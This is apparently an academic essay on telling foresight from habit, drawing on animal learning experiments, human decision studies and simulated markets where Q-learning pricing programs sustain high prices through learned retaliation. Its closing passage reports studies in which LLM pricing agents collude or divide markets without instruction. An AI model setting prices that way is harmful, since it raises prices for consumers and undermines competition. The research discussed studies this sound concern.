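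Conversely, the definition classes some agents who plan ahead as nonstrategic, which is at least as awkward. In a two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, such as chess, a player can work out the other side's payoffs from his own. The choice with the best worst case, if he may randomize, is then his part of an equilibrium. A man who searched many moves ahead for the best result he could guarantee, and who approached every other game in the same way, would be nonstrategic by this definition. Wright and Leyton-Brown accept such cases and explain that he would be treating every game as zero-sum, even one in which both sides could gain. That is a reasonable criticism of how he deals with other people, but he still plans thoroughly from expected consequences, and most of us would call his chess strategic.

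Learners are another case of this kind. The habitual shopkeeper would switch to cheese only after a few weeks of earning 1 from fish, so his behaviour would eventually fit the rival's new incentives even though he never used the rival's payoffs. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that many learning rules for repeated games require only the player's own payoffs, and that players who all use them settle into a form of equilibrium. A test that gives the player a description of the game and one chance to choose would not detect this adaptation.

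Inherited rules raise a different problem, because a behavioural model has to give an answer for every game. "Fight if you came first, otherwise give way" covers only one kind of contest, and we could extend it in many ways. Perhaps the animal would fight for its territory whatever the stakes, in which case its rule ignores all payoffs and is plainly nonstrategic. Perhaps it would give way to a rival that was starving and so had more to gain. Watching ordinary contests won't tell us which. Natural selection would eventually change the rule if the payoffs changed, but that doesn't help, because the model would then describe the population and not the animal. The customary shopkeeper raises the same problem. On the outside view, his price wars against local rivals already count as strategic, but on this view we can't say whether they do until we know what he would do in other games.

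If we can watch a player in other games, one pair that differs only in the rival's payoffs is enough to show that his rule uses those payoffs, provided he plays the two games differently. But we can't show that his rule ignores them, because however many times he doesn't respond to such a change, he might respond to the next one.

### Psychological models as useful fictions

Wright and Leyton-Brown don't try to describe the steps by which people reach a decision. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, doubts that any current economic model of individual choice describes them. Behavioural economists and researchers who study heuristics, or rules of thumb, often criticize expected utility theory for being merely as-if, and present their own models as accounts of what goes on in people's heads. Moscati replies that these models also require too much of the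 people they describe.

One of his examples is the priority heuristic, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues proposed for choices between gambles. Suppose a woman must choose between 90 for certain and an even chance of 200 or nothing. She first compares the worst outcomes, 90 and 0. If they differ by at least 20, a tenth of the best outcome, she takes the option with the better worst outcome. They do, so she takes the 90. If the difference were smaller, she would compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes, and then the best outcomes.

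The heuristic is harder to use than it looks, because its inventors don't expect people to use it when one option is worth at least twice as much as the other on average. If the prize were 1,000, the gamble would be worth 500 on average and she should simply take it. She therefore has to work out the averages to find out whether the heuristic applies, which is much of the effort it was meant to spare her. Moscati adds that few people would recognise these steps from their own experience. He argues that if the steps are unconscious, the only evidence for them is that they fit observed choices, which is also true of an as-if model.

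Moscati nevertheless rejects behaviourism, because economists need concepts such as preference and belief to explain choices and to predict how people would behave if something changed. He also rejects mentalism. Dietrich and List argue that we should accept the mental states our best theory is committed to, but Moscati objects that there is no single best theory. Some economists explain choices by preferences and others by heuristics, while psychologists refer to personality and emotion, and we can't accept all of these accounts. His alternative, "as-if mentalism", keeps the psychological concepts without assuming that they stand for anything in the mind. An economist could then usefully explain a shopkeeper's decision to fight as an attempt to frighten later rivals, without claiming that the shopkeeper had any such thought. Moscati limits his argument to the present state of decision theory.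 He thinks it extends to game theory but doesn't argue for this.

The best reply is that there is evidence besides choices and introspection. Someone using the priority heuristic should decide faster when the worst outcomes settle the choice, and should often ignore the other numbers. If she were multiplying and adding, she would need every number every time. Researchers can measure how long she takes and what she looks at, so a claim about unconscious steps can go beyond an as-if model and can turn out to be false. The fact that people can't do the sums consciously is only weak evidence that they don't do them unconsciously. We judge distance partly from the small difference between the images in our two eyes, though hardly anyone could do the trigonometry consciously.

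Choices alone can also rule out some explanations of how they were made. If the grocer switches to cheese as soon as he hears about the boat, and nothing else has changed, he isn't following the cautious rule or any other rule that leaves out the rival's payoffs. Moscati may be right that nobody yet knows the steps by which such a man decides, but we would know that he took those payoffs into account.

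## Can experiments tell foresight from habit?

Foresight and habit can produce the same behaviour for years, so an experimenter who wants to tell them apart has to change something. The outside and inside views disagree about what to call strategic, not about how any particular animal will behave. But anyone who holds the inside view needs a way to find out which agents acted on an expectation, and the example of the shopkeepers suggests one. The calculating shopkeeper stopped fighting when he learned where the newcomers came from, while the habitual shopkeeper stopped only after he had lost money. Psychologists have looked for the same difference since the early 1980s, at first in rats.

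### Making the reward repellent

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for goal-directed action, which *GOALIATH*, a paper on theories of goals, credits to his work with Cecilia Heyes. The belief criterion requires evidence that the agent knows how its behaviour is related to the outcome, so a rat that presses a lever only because pressing has been rewarded in the past fails it. The desire criterion requires evidence that the agent wants the outcome. A rat fails this one if it knows that pressing brings food but presses just as eagerly when it dislikes the food.

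The outcome devaluation test checks for both foresight and habit. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, with no lever available, the experimenter lets it eat pellets and makes it ill with an injection of lithium chloride, until it finds them repellent. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts how often it presses.

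Suppose a rat has only a stored value for pressing, say 10. It felt ill after eating, not after pressing, so the value is still 10 when it returns to the lever, and it should press as eagerly as before. A rat that expects pellets can combine this expectation with its new dislike of them, and should press less from the start. Pressing has never brought it a pellet it disliked, so it must have put together two things it learned separately. The lever has to be disconnected because, if pellets still arrived, the first rat's value for pressing would soon fall too, and the experimenter couldn't tell the two rats apart.

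A rat might also press less because it feels unwell or has come to fear the chamber. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, controlled for this by giving their rats a second food that arrived whether they pressed or not. One group then learned to dislike the food it had worked for, and the other the free food. The first group pressed less, although later tests confirmed the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference must have come from what pressing used to produce. That group didn't stop pressing entirely, and Dickinson speculated that the remaining presses were habitual.

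The rats may still not have known that pressing the lever produced pellets. The lever may have come to remind them of pellets, and so put them off once the pellets did. Researchers therefore often add a second test, in which they change the link between action and result, for example by delivering food just as often when the rat does nothing. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) describes a definition on which an action is goal-directed only if it is sensitive to both kinds of change. But a rat usually discovers the new link by experience, and a learner with only stored values would gradually adjust to it as well. The second test is therefore better evidence of foresight if the animal adjusts before it has had time to learn from new results.

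Heyes and Dickinson emphasized that their criteria were useful in practice more than that they were logically decisive. As in most science, no experiment can test a single belief in isolation, because a sceptic can always keep a rival explanation by changing some background assumption. After the 1981 experiment, however, a sceptic has to explain why an aversion to one food should reduce pressing more than an equally strong aversion to another.

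### After long practice

In 1982 Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing a lever for food they now disliked. Psychologists call such a response a habit. The usual explanation is that repetition strengthens a direct link between the situation and the response, until the sight of the lever alone triggers pressing. An animal can therefore perform the same action with foresight in its first week and without it later. The effect depends on the set-up, however. Rats that could choose between two responses during training stayed sensitive to the value of the food even after long practice. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) also notes that researchers have not always replicated the effect of long training in animals.

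*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments that failed to show that longer practice makes people more likely to act out of habit, although people seem to have many habits. In one experiment, a square on a screen warned students that an electric shock was coming to their left or right wrist, and they could avoid it by pressing a foot pedal on the same side. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. A student acting out of habit should have kept pressing the pedal for that wrist, but longer practice didn't make this more likely. The other four experiments, in which people worked to avoid a loud noise, to earn points or, in two cases, to earn snacks, also failed to show the expected effect.

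The snack experiments repeated the only earlier success in people, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. Participants in the 2009 study pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days carried on. Two more teams have since failed to reproduce this difference. In their experiments, most people in both groups carried on pressing, and the teams concluded that one day of training on this task was enough to form a habit.

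Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it on the spot, so they might have been saving it for later, or pressing because they were bored. The new experiment used money instead, so that pressing for the devalued outcome lost them money. Among 107 people, three days of training again had no more effect than one, but this time most participants adjusted their behaviour. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the new instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the two teams' data and found that apparent habits were again more common among people for whom the devaluation had worked badly.

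Their explanation is more convincing than the idea that habits reach full strength in a day, and it applies outside the laboratory too. A shopkeeper who keeps fighting a price war after it is no longer profitable may be acting out of habit, but he may also have misheard the news or have a grudge against the newcomer. Passing a devaluation test is therefore stronger evidence for foresight than failing it is against. De Wit and colleagues add that a failure could come from a strong habit or weak planning, and that the test alone can't show which.

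Changing the link between response and reward doesn't help much either. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which responding prevents the reward, and it failed to reveal habits. One likely reason for all these failures is that people can override a habit if they have time to think. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes experiments in which people switched between two sets of responses, one of which they had practised more than the other. After very long practice, they favoured the more familiar responses when they answered within about half a second to a second. After two and a half to three seconds, this effect had largely gone.

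Another possible reason is that laboratory training is too short. In one diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite, a new habit took 66 days to form on average. They also describe a field experiment in which people who said they habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but didn't eat stale popcorn in a meeting room. They must all have been able to foresee how stale popcorn would taste, but they didn't use that foresight, at least while the film was on. On the inside view, we therefore have to ask whether a particular action was strategic, not just whether the person can plan.

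### Two kinds of learner

Computer scientists make a similar distinction between two ways of learning from rewards. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each result, as the habitual shopkeeper does. Q-learning, which some pricing programs use, is model-free. A model-based learner also learns what each action tends to lead to, and uses this to work out which action is best. The two kinds of learner correspond roughly to the upper two of Bermúdez's levels of rationality.

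Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which the two kinds of learner make different choices. Seventeen people each played about 200 rounds. In every round, a participant first chose between two symbols, which led to one of two coloured screens, say green and yellow. The left symbol led to green 70 per cent of the time and to yellow 30 per cent, while the right symbol did the reverse. On the screen that appeared, the participant chose between two more options, each with its own chance of winning money. The 70 and 30 per cent probabilities never changed, but the chances of winning drifted slowly, so participants had a reason to keep learning.

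Suppose all the options have won half the time so far, and every estimate is 0.5. A participant chooses the left symbol, lands on yellow, the rarer result, and wins. If she is a model-free learner who moves each estimate a fifth of the way towards the latest result, her estimate for the left symbol rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Her estimate for the right symbol is still 0.5, so she chooses left again.

If she is a model-based learner, she credits the win to the yellow screen and raises her estimate for yellow to 0.6. The left symbol is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and the right symbol is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. She switches to the right symbol, although she has just won with the left one, because the right symbol is the better way to reach yellow. The same arithmetic gives the other three cases:

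| After choosing the left symbol | Model-free learner's next choice | Model-based learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common screen (green), win | Left | Left |
| Common screen (green), no win | Right | Right |
| Rare screen (yellow), win | Left | Right |
| Rare screen (yellow), no win | Right | Left |

Model-free and model-based learning predict different choices only after rare screens. On average, a win made participants more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts, but the size of the effect depended on whether the screen was common or rare, which only model-based learning predicts. Individually, 14 of the 17 participants showed the first pattern and ten showed the second, including seven who showed both. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that blended the two kinds of learning, the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based.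 Later studies have also found mixtures, including *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), which studied people with alcohol use disorder.

Daw and colleagues also scanned participants' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds when rewards are better or worse than predicted, reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, although the researchers had expected only model-free ones. It reflected model-based predictions more strongly in people whose choices did too. Habit and foresight may therefore not be fully separate in the brain.

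The percentages don't measure how much foresight people have. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) points out that the original task gives people little incentive to be model-based. Someone who could plan might reasonably choose not to. A participant who planned but misunderstood how the symbols and screens were connected could also look model-free, like the people who misunderstood the instructions in the experiment with money.

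Another rival explanation is that people plan, but choose whole sequences of actions at once. For example, a participant who has just won by choosing left twice may decide to repeat "left, left" as a unit, without considering which screen will come up in between. Her first choice then looks model-free even though she selected the sequence for its expected result. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) tried to separate these explanations and found evidence that people use both model-free learning and action sequences.

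de Wit and colleagues review studies that compared the two-step task with outcome devaluation. People who were more model-based in the task adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, but model-free scores were unrelated to performance on the devaluation test. If model-free learning were the same as habit, people who relied on it more should have found it harder to stop responding for the devalued outcome. The two-step task therefore seems to be a reasonable measure of planning, but it is doubtful as a measure of habit.

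### Jays that move their food

When subjects press a lever or choose between Tibetan characters, which Daw and colleagues used as symbols, nobody else's decision affects the result, so neither task is a game in the sense used here. Hiding food from thieves is closer to one. Western scrub-jays bury food and return for it later, but other jays that watched them may remember the place and get there first. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson, in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*, report that the birds search less for hidden food that has lost its value, so they seem to anticipate what they will find. It is harder to find out whether they also anticipate theft.

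In 2001 Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton let scrub-jays hide worms in a tray of sand, either in private or while another jay watched from the next cage. Three hours later each bird got its tray back, along with a new one, and could dig up its worms in private. In the first round of tests, seven jays that had stolen food in an earlier experiment reburied 44 per cent of the worms they dug up if they had been watched, compared with 6 per cent if they had hidden them in private. A repeat of the experiment in another laboratory gave figures of 28 and 8 per cent. After being watched, the birds mostly chose new places that the other jay had not seen.

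The birds could also keep track of which tray was at risk. When they filled one tray in front of another jay and a second in private, and then got both back together, they reburied 45 per cent of the worms they recovered from the watched tray and 4 per cent of those from the private one. But seven jays that had watched others hide food and had never stolen any showed no reliable difference. Another seven, which had stolen food without seeing it hidden, behaved like the first group.

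Stored values do not easily explain the thieves' behaviour. All the jays had the same experience of hiding and recovering food, so moving worms should have had much the same stored value in each group. Emery and Clayton suggested that the thieves had applied their own experience of stealing to the risk that another bird would steal from them. If so, they foresaw another animal's action and chose their own in response, which would satisfy even a demanding version of the inside view.

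van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, reproduced the main pattern in a simulated bird that had no idea of theft. It had a memory for where it had hidden and recovered food, and a level of stress. Being watched raised its stress, which made it bury more, including digging up and reburying worms it had already hidden. Later it remembered putting worms in many places that were now empty. Each unsuccessful search raised its stress again, so it moved more worms even though it was now alone and had no memory of being watched.

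The simulated bird also moved more food after a dominant bird had watched it than after a subordinate one had, as real jays do. The only rule it was assumed to have learned from experience was to hide food far from other birds. It therefore hid fewer worms in the tray nearest the onlooker. Without needing a separate rule about which tray was riskier, it then had more failed searches there and later moved a larger share of those worms.

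van der Vaart and colleagues did not claim to have shown that real jays work this way, only that these experiments could not rule it out. They had adjusted three settings to match the birds' behaviour, so the match was not in itself strong evidence for the model. They had to add another assumption to explain the thieves, namely that only birds that had stolen food knew trays could be moved between cages, and so found a neighbour stressful. But the model also made predictions that other researchers could test. One was that any source of stress should make jays move more food, whether or not another bird was involved.

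Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested whether failed searches cause stress that makes jays hide more food. Each of eight jays hid up to 20 peanuts in a tray, and the experimenters secretly removed them all. Later the bird received 40 fresh peanuts and either the robbed tray or one in which it had never hidden anything. If the stress explanation were right, the birds should have hidden more after the theft, but they hid about the same number in both cases. They had apparently noticed the loss, because they put a smaller share of the new peanuts in the robbed tray than in the tray that had always been empty.

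In their other experiment, the same birds hid marked peanut halves in a single tray during two sessions, one in private and one in front of another jay. They later retrieved a larger proportion of the pieces they had hidden while watched than of those they had hidden in private. General stress should have made them move neighbouring pieces too, regardless of session. This is stronger evidence against the simulation than the other result, which depends on finding no difference among only eight birds.

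The experiments don't rule out every explanation based on stress. Thom and Clayton counted how much food the birds had hidden at the end of the first session, not how often the birds moved each piece while hiding it, so the early reburying in the simulation may still have happened. In explaining a different experiment, van der Vaart and colleagues had also suggested that a jay might connect particular hiding places with the stress it felt there. A bird that moved food from places that made it uneasy would pass Thom and Clayton's test without expecting anyone to steal its food. Its unease would be a stored value, attached to a place instead of an action.

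*Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* (Amodio, Farrar and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments with a related species, some of them repeats of earlier work. In one, seven jays could hide nuts in a tray that another bird could see or in one that it couldn't. Jays protecting their caches should prefer the hidden tray more when the onlooker hasn't already eaten its fill of that kind of nut. The median share they put there was 17 per cent in that case and 50 per cent when the onlooker was full, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Amodio and colleagues, who include Clayton, concluded that the results raise questions about the reliability of earlier findings.

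An experimenter could test more directly for foresight of theft by letting a jay hide food in front of another bird, then showing the jay that the other bird can no longer reach the tray. A jay that moves food to prevent theft should now leave the food where it is, but one that moves food because the hiding place makes it uneasy should still move it, at least the first few times.

### Learners that store predictions

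The tests so far treat an agent as having either a stored value or a model it can use for planning. Some learners have something in between, called a successor representation, which stores predictions of the situations that usually follow. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* (2023) gives the formula for the value of a situation *s*:

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) *R*(*s*′)

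Here *M*(*s*, *s*′) is the number of times the learner expects to visit situation *s*′ after *s*, with later visits usually counting for less, and *R*(*s*′) is the reward there. The sum runs over all situations that might follow.

A fourth shopkeeper might keep a tally of the years that follow each response. In his experience, fighting has been followed by one year of price war and two years alone, and sharing by three shared years. He multiplies these numbers by what each kind of year is worth, without discounting later years. Fighting comes to 1 × 2 + 2 × 10 = 22 and sharing to 3 × 5 = 15, so he fights.

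Then his landlord announces that he will take half the shop's earnings in any year without a competitor. A year alone is now worth 5, so fighting is worth only 2 + 2 × 5 = 12. The tallying shopkeeper shares with the next rival, without losing money first. He would pass a devaluation test, since the news changed only what the results were worth. Suppose instead that the landlord takes no share, but the shopkeeper learns that the newcomers are foreigners who know nothing of earlier fights. His tally still shows two years alone after a price war, each worth 10, so he keeps fighting until enough bad years have changed it.

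His tally also depends on his past behaviour. *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* (2024) explains that such predictions assume the learner will keep following the same policy. If he decided to treat later rivals differently, the tally could wrongly predict what sharing with the first would lead to.

People seem to rely partly on stored predictions of which situations will follow. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports evidence from Momennejad and colleagues that people have difficulty when the links between situations change. Momennejad and colleagues called this a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) explains how a brain could build such predictions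 using the mechanisms of model-free learning. This might help explain why Daw and colleagues found both model-based and model-free predictions in the same brain region. Their task could not easily identify a learner that relies on stored predictions, because the 70 and 30 per cent probabilities never changed and a stored prediction of the screens would have stayed accurate.

On the inside view, the tallying shopkeeper has a good claim to be a strategist. His tally represents what fighting leads to, can be wrong, and helps decide what he does, and he compares his options by their expected results. But he can't revise those expectations when he hears that his rivals have changed. This is a serious limitation in a game, where the result of an action depends on other people's decisions. To detect it, an experimenter has to change the rival, not just the value of the result, make sure the agent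 knows, and see what it does before the next result comes in.

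## Can deterrence be learned without foresight? The case of pricing algorithms

A price war loses money at first and is profitable only if it changes what rivals do later, so deterrence seems to need foresight more than most strategic behaviour does. The shopkeeper who cuts prices out of habit suggests that deterrence might work without foresight, but he is only a hypothetical example. Researchers can test the idea in simulated markets, where they can read a program's whole decision rule and replace its rival whenever they like.

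Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two simple learning programs in such a market. Each sells a product that costs 1 to supply. The products are similar but not identical, so the cheaper one attracts more customers but not all of them. den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, calculate that in the Nash equilibrium of a single period, which is the competitive benchmark, each firm would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223. If the firms set prices together to earn as much as possible, each would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.338. The programs choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

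### How the programs learn

A program bases its price only on the two prices charged in the previous period. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and the program keeps a stored value for each of the 15 prices in each situation, 3,375 values in all. It starts with no knowledge of demand or of how its rival decides. The learning method is Q-learning, a form of the model-free learning that psychologists contrast with planning. After charging price *p* in situation *s*, the program observes its profit π and the new situation *s*′, and changes one stored value:

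*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α [π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)]

α is the learning rate, 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is the discount factor, 0.95, which makes profit count 5 per cent less for each period of delay. The last term is the highest stored value in the new situation. The program moves the old value 15 per cent of the way towards the sum of the profit it has just earned and the discounted value of the new situation.

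Suppose both programs charged 1.78 last time. If both keep charging 1.78, each earns 0.322 per period, which is worth 0.322/(1 − 0.95) = 6.44 over an unlimited future. Suppose one program has stored 6.44 as the value of charging 1.78 and 6.5 as the value of charging 1.62, so it undercuts. It earns 0.354 this period, but the best stored value in the new situation is only 5.8, because low prices have usually followed. The program therefore updates the value of undercutting to 0.85 × 6.5 + 0.15 × (0.354 + 0.95 × 5.8) = 6.40. This is less than 6.44, so the next time both programs have charged 1.78, it will keep its price there. It has learned not to undercut without storing anything about how its rival responds.

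The programs also need to try prices that look bad, so they choose at random at first and then less and less often. In the main experiment, the probability of a random choice is still about two-thirds after 100,000 periods and falls to 2 per cent after a million. Calvano and colleagues stopped each session once neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

Across the settings tested, the programs earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make. In the main experiment the figure was 85 per cent, and a typical final price was 1.78, about a fifth above the competitive level. With three firms the figure was still 64 per cent, and with four it was 56 per cent. Profits were much closer to the competitive level when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to the future, as we would expect if high prices depend on what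 rivals do later.

### What happened after an undercut

Once prices had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, then let both follow their learned rules. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period. The program that had undercut also kept its price low, although its rival had still been charging the high price during the undercut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of sessions, the program lost more by undercutting than it gained.

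Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms maintain by rewarding restraint and punishing undercutting. Calvano and colleagues concluded that their programs had learned to collude in this sense without communicating or being instructed to collude. They also found that after a small undercut, both prices fell further than the undercut, which would be unlikely if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point.

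### High prices without threats

Several critics offer simpler explanations of the high prices. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that bought and sold stored electricity, and argued that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration. A program that has rarely tried a low price may not have learned that low prices are profitable. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, tested this by making programs explore more thoroughly, and found that programs that had seemed to collude began to compete.

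*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that how programs explore matters, as well as how much. It compared two methods in a market where the products were identical, the cost was 1 and the monopoly price was 2. In the first, a program's estimate of each price's value starts far too high, so the estimate falls when the program tries that price, and the program moves on to another. Programs that explored only in this way settled on high prices even when they had no memory and so could not punish anyone. In the second, programs explored at random. Those without memory settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those that had a memory and gave enough weight to future profits still earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profits. Poor exploration can therefore produce what Calvano and colleagues call spurious collusion, but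 it doesn't explain why memory and the weight given to future profits made such a difference when exploration was random.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that programs can cooperate even when retaliation is impossible. Two players each have 2 dollars, which they can keep or put into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor *g*, and the players split it equally. If *g* is 1.8, each player ends up with 3.60 dollars when both invest and 2 when neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets 1.80 and the other gets 3.80. Each player does better by keeping the money, whatever the other does, yet two Q-learning programs with no record of past play spent much of their time investing.

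While both programs invest, the value of investing stays high. Occasionally one keeps its money at random and earns 3.80, which raises its value of keeping until it switches. The other soon switches too, and the value of keeping then falls for both, because keeping earns much less when the other program also keeps. Since they now seldom invest, they hardly revise the value of investing, which stays near its old level, so both return to investing. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling", because programs that experiment independently end up making the same mistakes together. In a simplified version where both start with the same values, the coupling can last only if the rate of random choice is below 1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*), which is about 67 per cent when *g* is 1.8 and 18 per cent when it is 1.2.

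This convincingly shows that high prices are not proof of threats. Calvano and colleagues accept the mechanism but point out that it works only when random exploration is limited, and that memoryless programs learn to compete when they explore more or start from neutral values.

A third explanation is that some programs learn only about the price they actually charged. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) gives the example of a firm that charges 7 while its rival charges 8. One kind of program learns only how much it earned at 7. Another also works out what it would have earned at 6 or any other price, given the rival's 8. When the programs ignored future profits, in a market with a cost of 2 and a monopoly price of 10, the first kind settled on prices well above cost, while the second quickly reached the competitive price.

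Calvano and colleagues attribute the first result to the high starting values. But Asker and colleagues also added random exploration, for twice as long as their programs had needed to settle, and found that it lowered prices only to a limited extent. The two teams disagree about how much exploration is enough, but their findings overlap more than this dispute suggests. When Asker and colleagues gave weight to the future, even the programs that considered other prices charged more than the competitive price, partly because lower profit would follow an undercut. Much of the price rise in their experiments still had nothing to do with punishment.

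### Testing the retaliation

den Boer and colleagues examined the retaliation itself. They reduced the market to two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one, which leaves only 16 possible rules for each firm. One of these is "win-stay, lose-shift": charge the high price if both firms charged the same price last time, and otherwise charge the low one. If a firm undercuts a rival that follows this rule, both charge the low price in the next period and then both return to the high one. The undercut gains 0.030 at first, but the following period costs 0.95 × (0.338 − 0.223) = 0.109, so it doesn't pay.

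Both programs ended up with this rule in 41 per cent of 1,000 runs. In another 2.4 per cent, both would have answered a single undercut with low prices for ever. In about 53 per cent, the two rules were not an equilibrium, although many of those runs also produced high prices. Den Boer and colleagues reasonably concluded that the programs do not systematically learn to collude. But the runs in which both programs learned this rule are enough to show that deterrence can be learned without foresight, because each program's rule made undercutting unprofitable for the other and neither program had forecast anything. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), which also used a simplified market, the most successful programs learned the same rule.

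With 15 prices, nobody can check every pair of rules, so researchers have forced one firm to undercut the other and observed what happens next. Den Boer and colleagues showed that this test can mislead. Suppose both firms charge the low price only in the period after firm 1 undercuts firm 2, and otherwise charge the high price. If firm 1 is forced to undercut, both firms charge the low price once and then return to the high one, and firm 1 loses money. This looks like collusion, but firm 2 could undercut in every period and firm 1 would never respond.

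Calvano and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They compared each program's final rule with the best response to its rival's rule. In about half the sessions of their main experiment, both programs were playing a best response at the prices they had settled on. On average, the programs earned only 0.2 per cent less than the profit available.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. They confirmed that prices fall and recover after an undercut, and that a one-period undercut loses money in 92 per cent of pairs. They then froze one program's rule and calculated the other's best long-term plan against it. On average, this plan earned 17.5 per cent more than the other program's own behaviour. In a check with five pairs trained the same way as the original programs, the gain was 10.4 per cent.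 They think the earlier figure was much lower because it measured single departures from a program's rule, whereas theirs allowed an entirely new plan.

They also forced programs to raise their prices. In 960 pairs the other program cut its price just as it would have after an undercut, even though it benefits when its competitor charges more. In nine pairs out of ten, the programs would return to the same prices, or the same short cycle of prices, from any of the 225 situations, so any disturbance would look like an offence followed by punishment and forgiveness. In 2022, Epivent and Lambin had reported the same response to price rises. Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that a rule can punish every departure from the agreed prices, including increases, and still support collusion. That is true in theory, although they admit they find it puzzling that programs would learn such a rule.

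*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports more evidence of such threats from another kind of learning program, which adjusts its pricing rule directly as well as estimating values, and can set any price instead of choosing from a list. In successful runs, the programs retaliated in a way that discouraged undercutting. Where retaliation did not support high prices, a program could typically have gained only hundredths of a per cent by departing from them.

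The original programs seem to have learned a limited kind of deterrence. Their responses make a brief undercut unprofitable but would not stop a rival that could plan a longer series of undercuts. This is about what we should expect from trial and error, since random exploration produces many single undercuts but very few well-designed sequences of them. A planner would also have had little reason to go through the training, because the programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. As den Boer and colleagues point out, with a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 165 periods makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the total value.

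### Does a stored value already look ahead?

Perhaps these programs have foresight after all. A stored value of 6.40 for undercutting estimates all the discounted profit that will follow, minus any losses from retaliation. The estimate can be too high or too low, and it helps determine the price. One could therefore fairly say that it represents the consequences of undercutting in the form that matters most to a firm.

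The opposite answer is that the number represents how good the consequences are but not what they are. A value of 6.40 could stand for a profit of 0.32 in every period, or for no profit in the first period and 0.337 in every later one. The program cannot tell these two futures apart, so if a new tax took half of all profits above 0.3, it could not work out which values to lower. It would have to pay the tax for a while to find out, as a rat with only stored values would have to press the lever and taste the spoiled food again.

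The programs also adapted slowly to new rivals. When Calvano and colleagues paired settled programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. The programs kept trying prices that had worked with the old partner, and recovered only by learning again, though in less than a tenth of the original time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off before changing the partners, and prices fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A planner who knew nothing about a new partner might also do badly at first, so the drop doesn't prove that the programs lack foresight. But we could tell a planner about the new partner in advance, whereas these programs take in only prices and their own profits.

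On the inside view, the second answer is better, because the program can't recover events from the stored value that summarizes them. On the outside view, the two-price programs that learned win-stay, lose-shift are strategic whichever answer is right, because each program's rule is a best response to the other's.

### Language models that give reasons

Language models can read a sentence of news about a rival and write out their reasons before setting a price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, examined whether they also collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that older pricing programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. A language model has already learned from a vast body of text, so a firm can use it in a new market with a page of instructions.

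*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that earlier work had found language models colluding without explicit instructions to do so or any direct means of communication. In its own experiments, models decided how much of several goods to supply, and they divided the market between them. Dividing a market keeps prices up because each firm faces less competition in the goods it specializes in.

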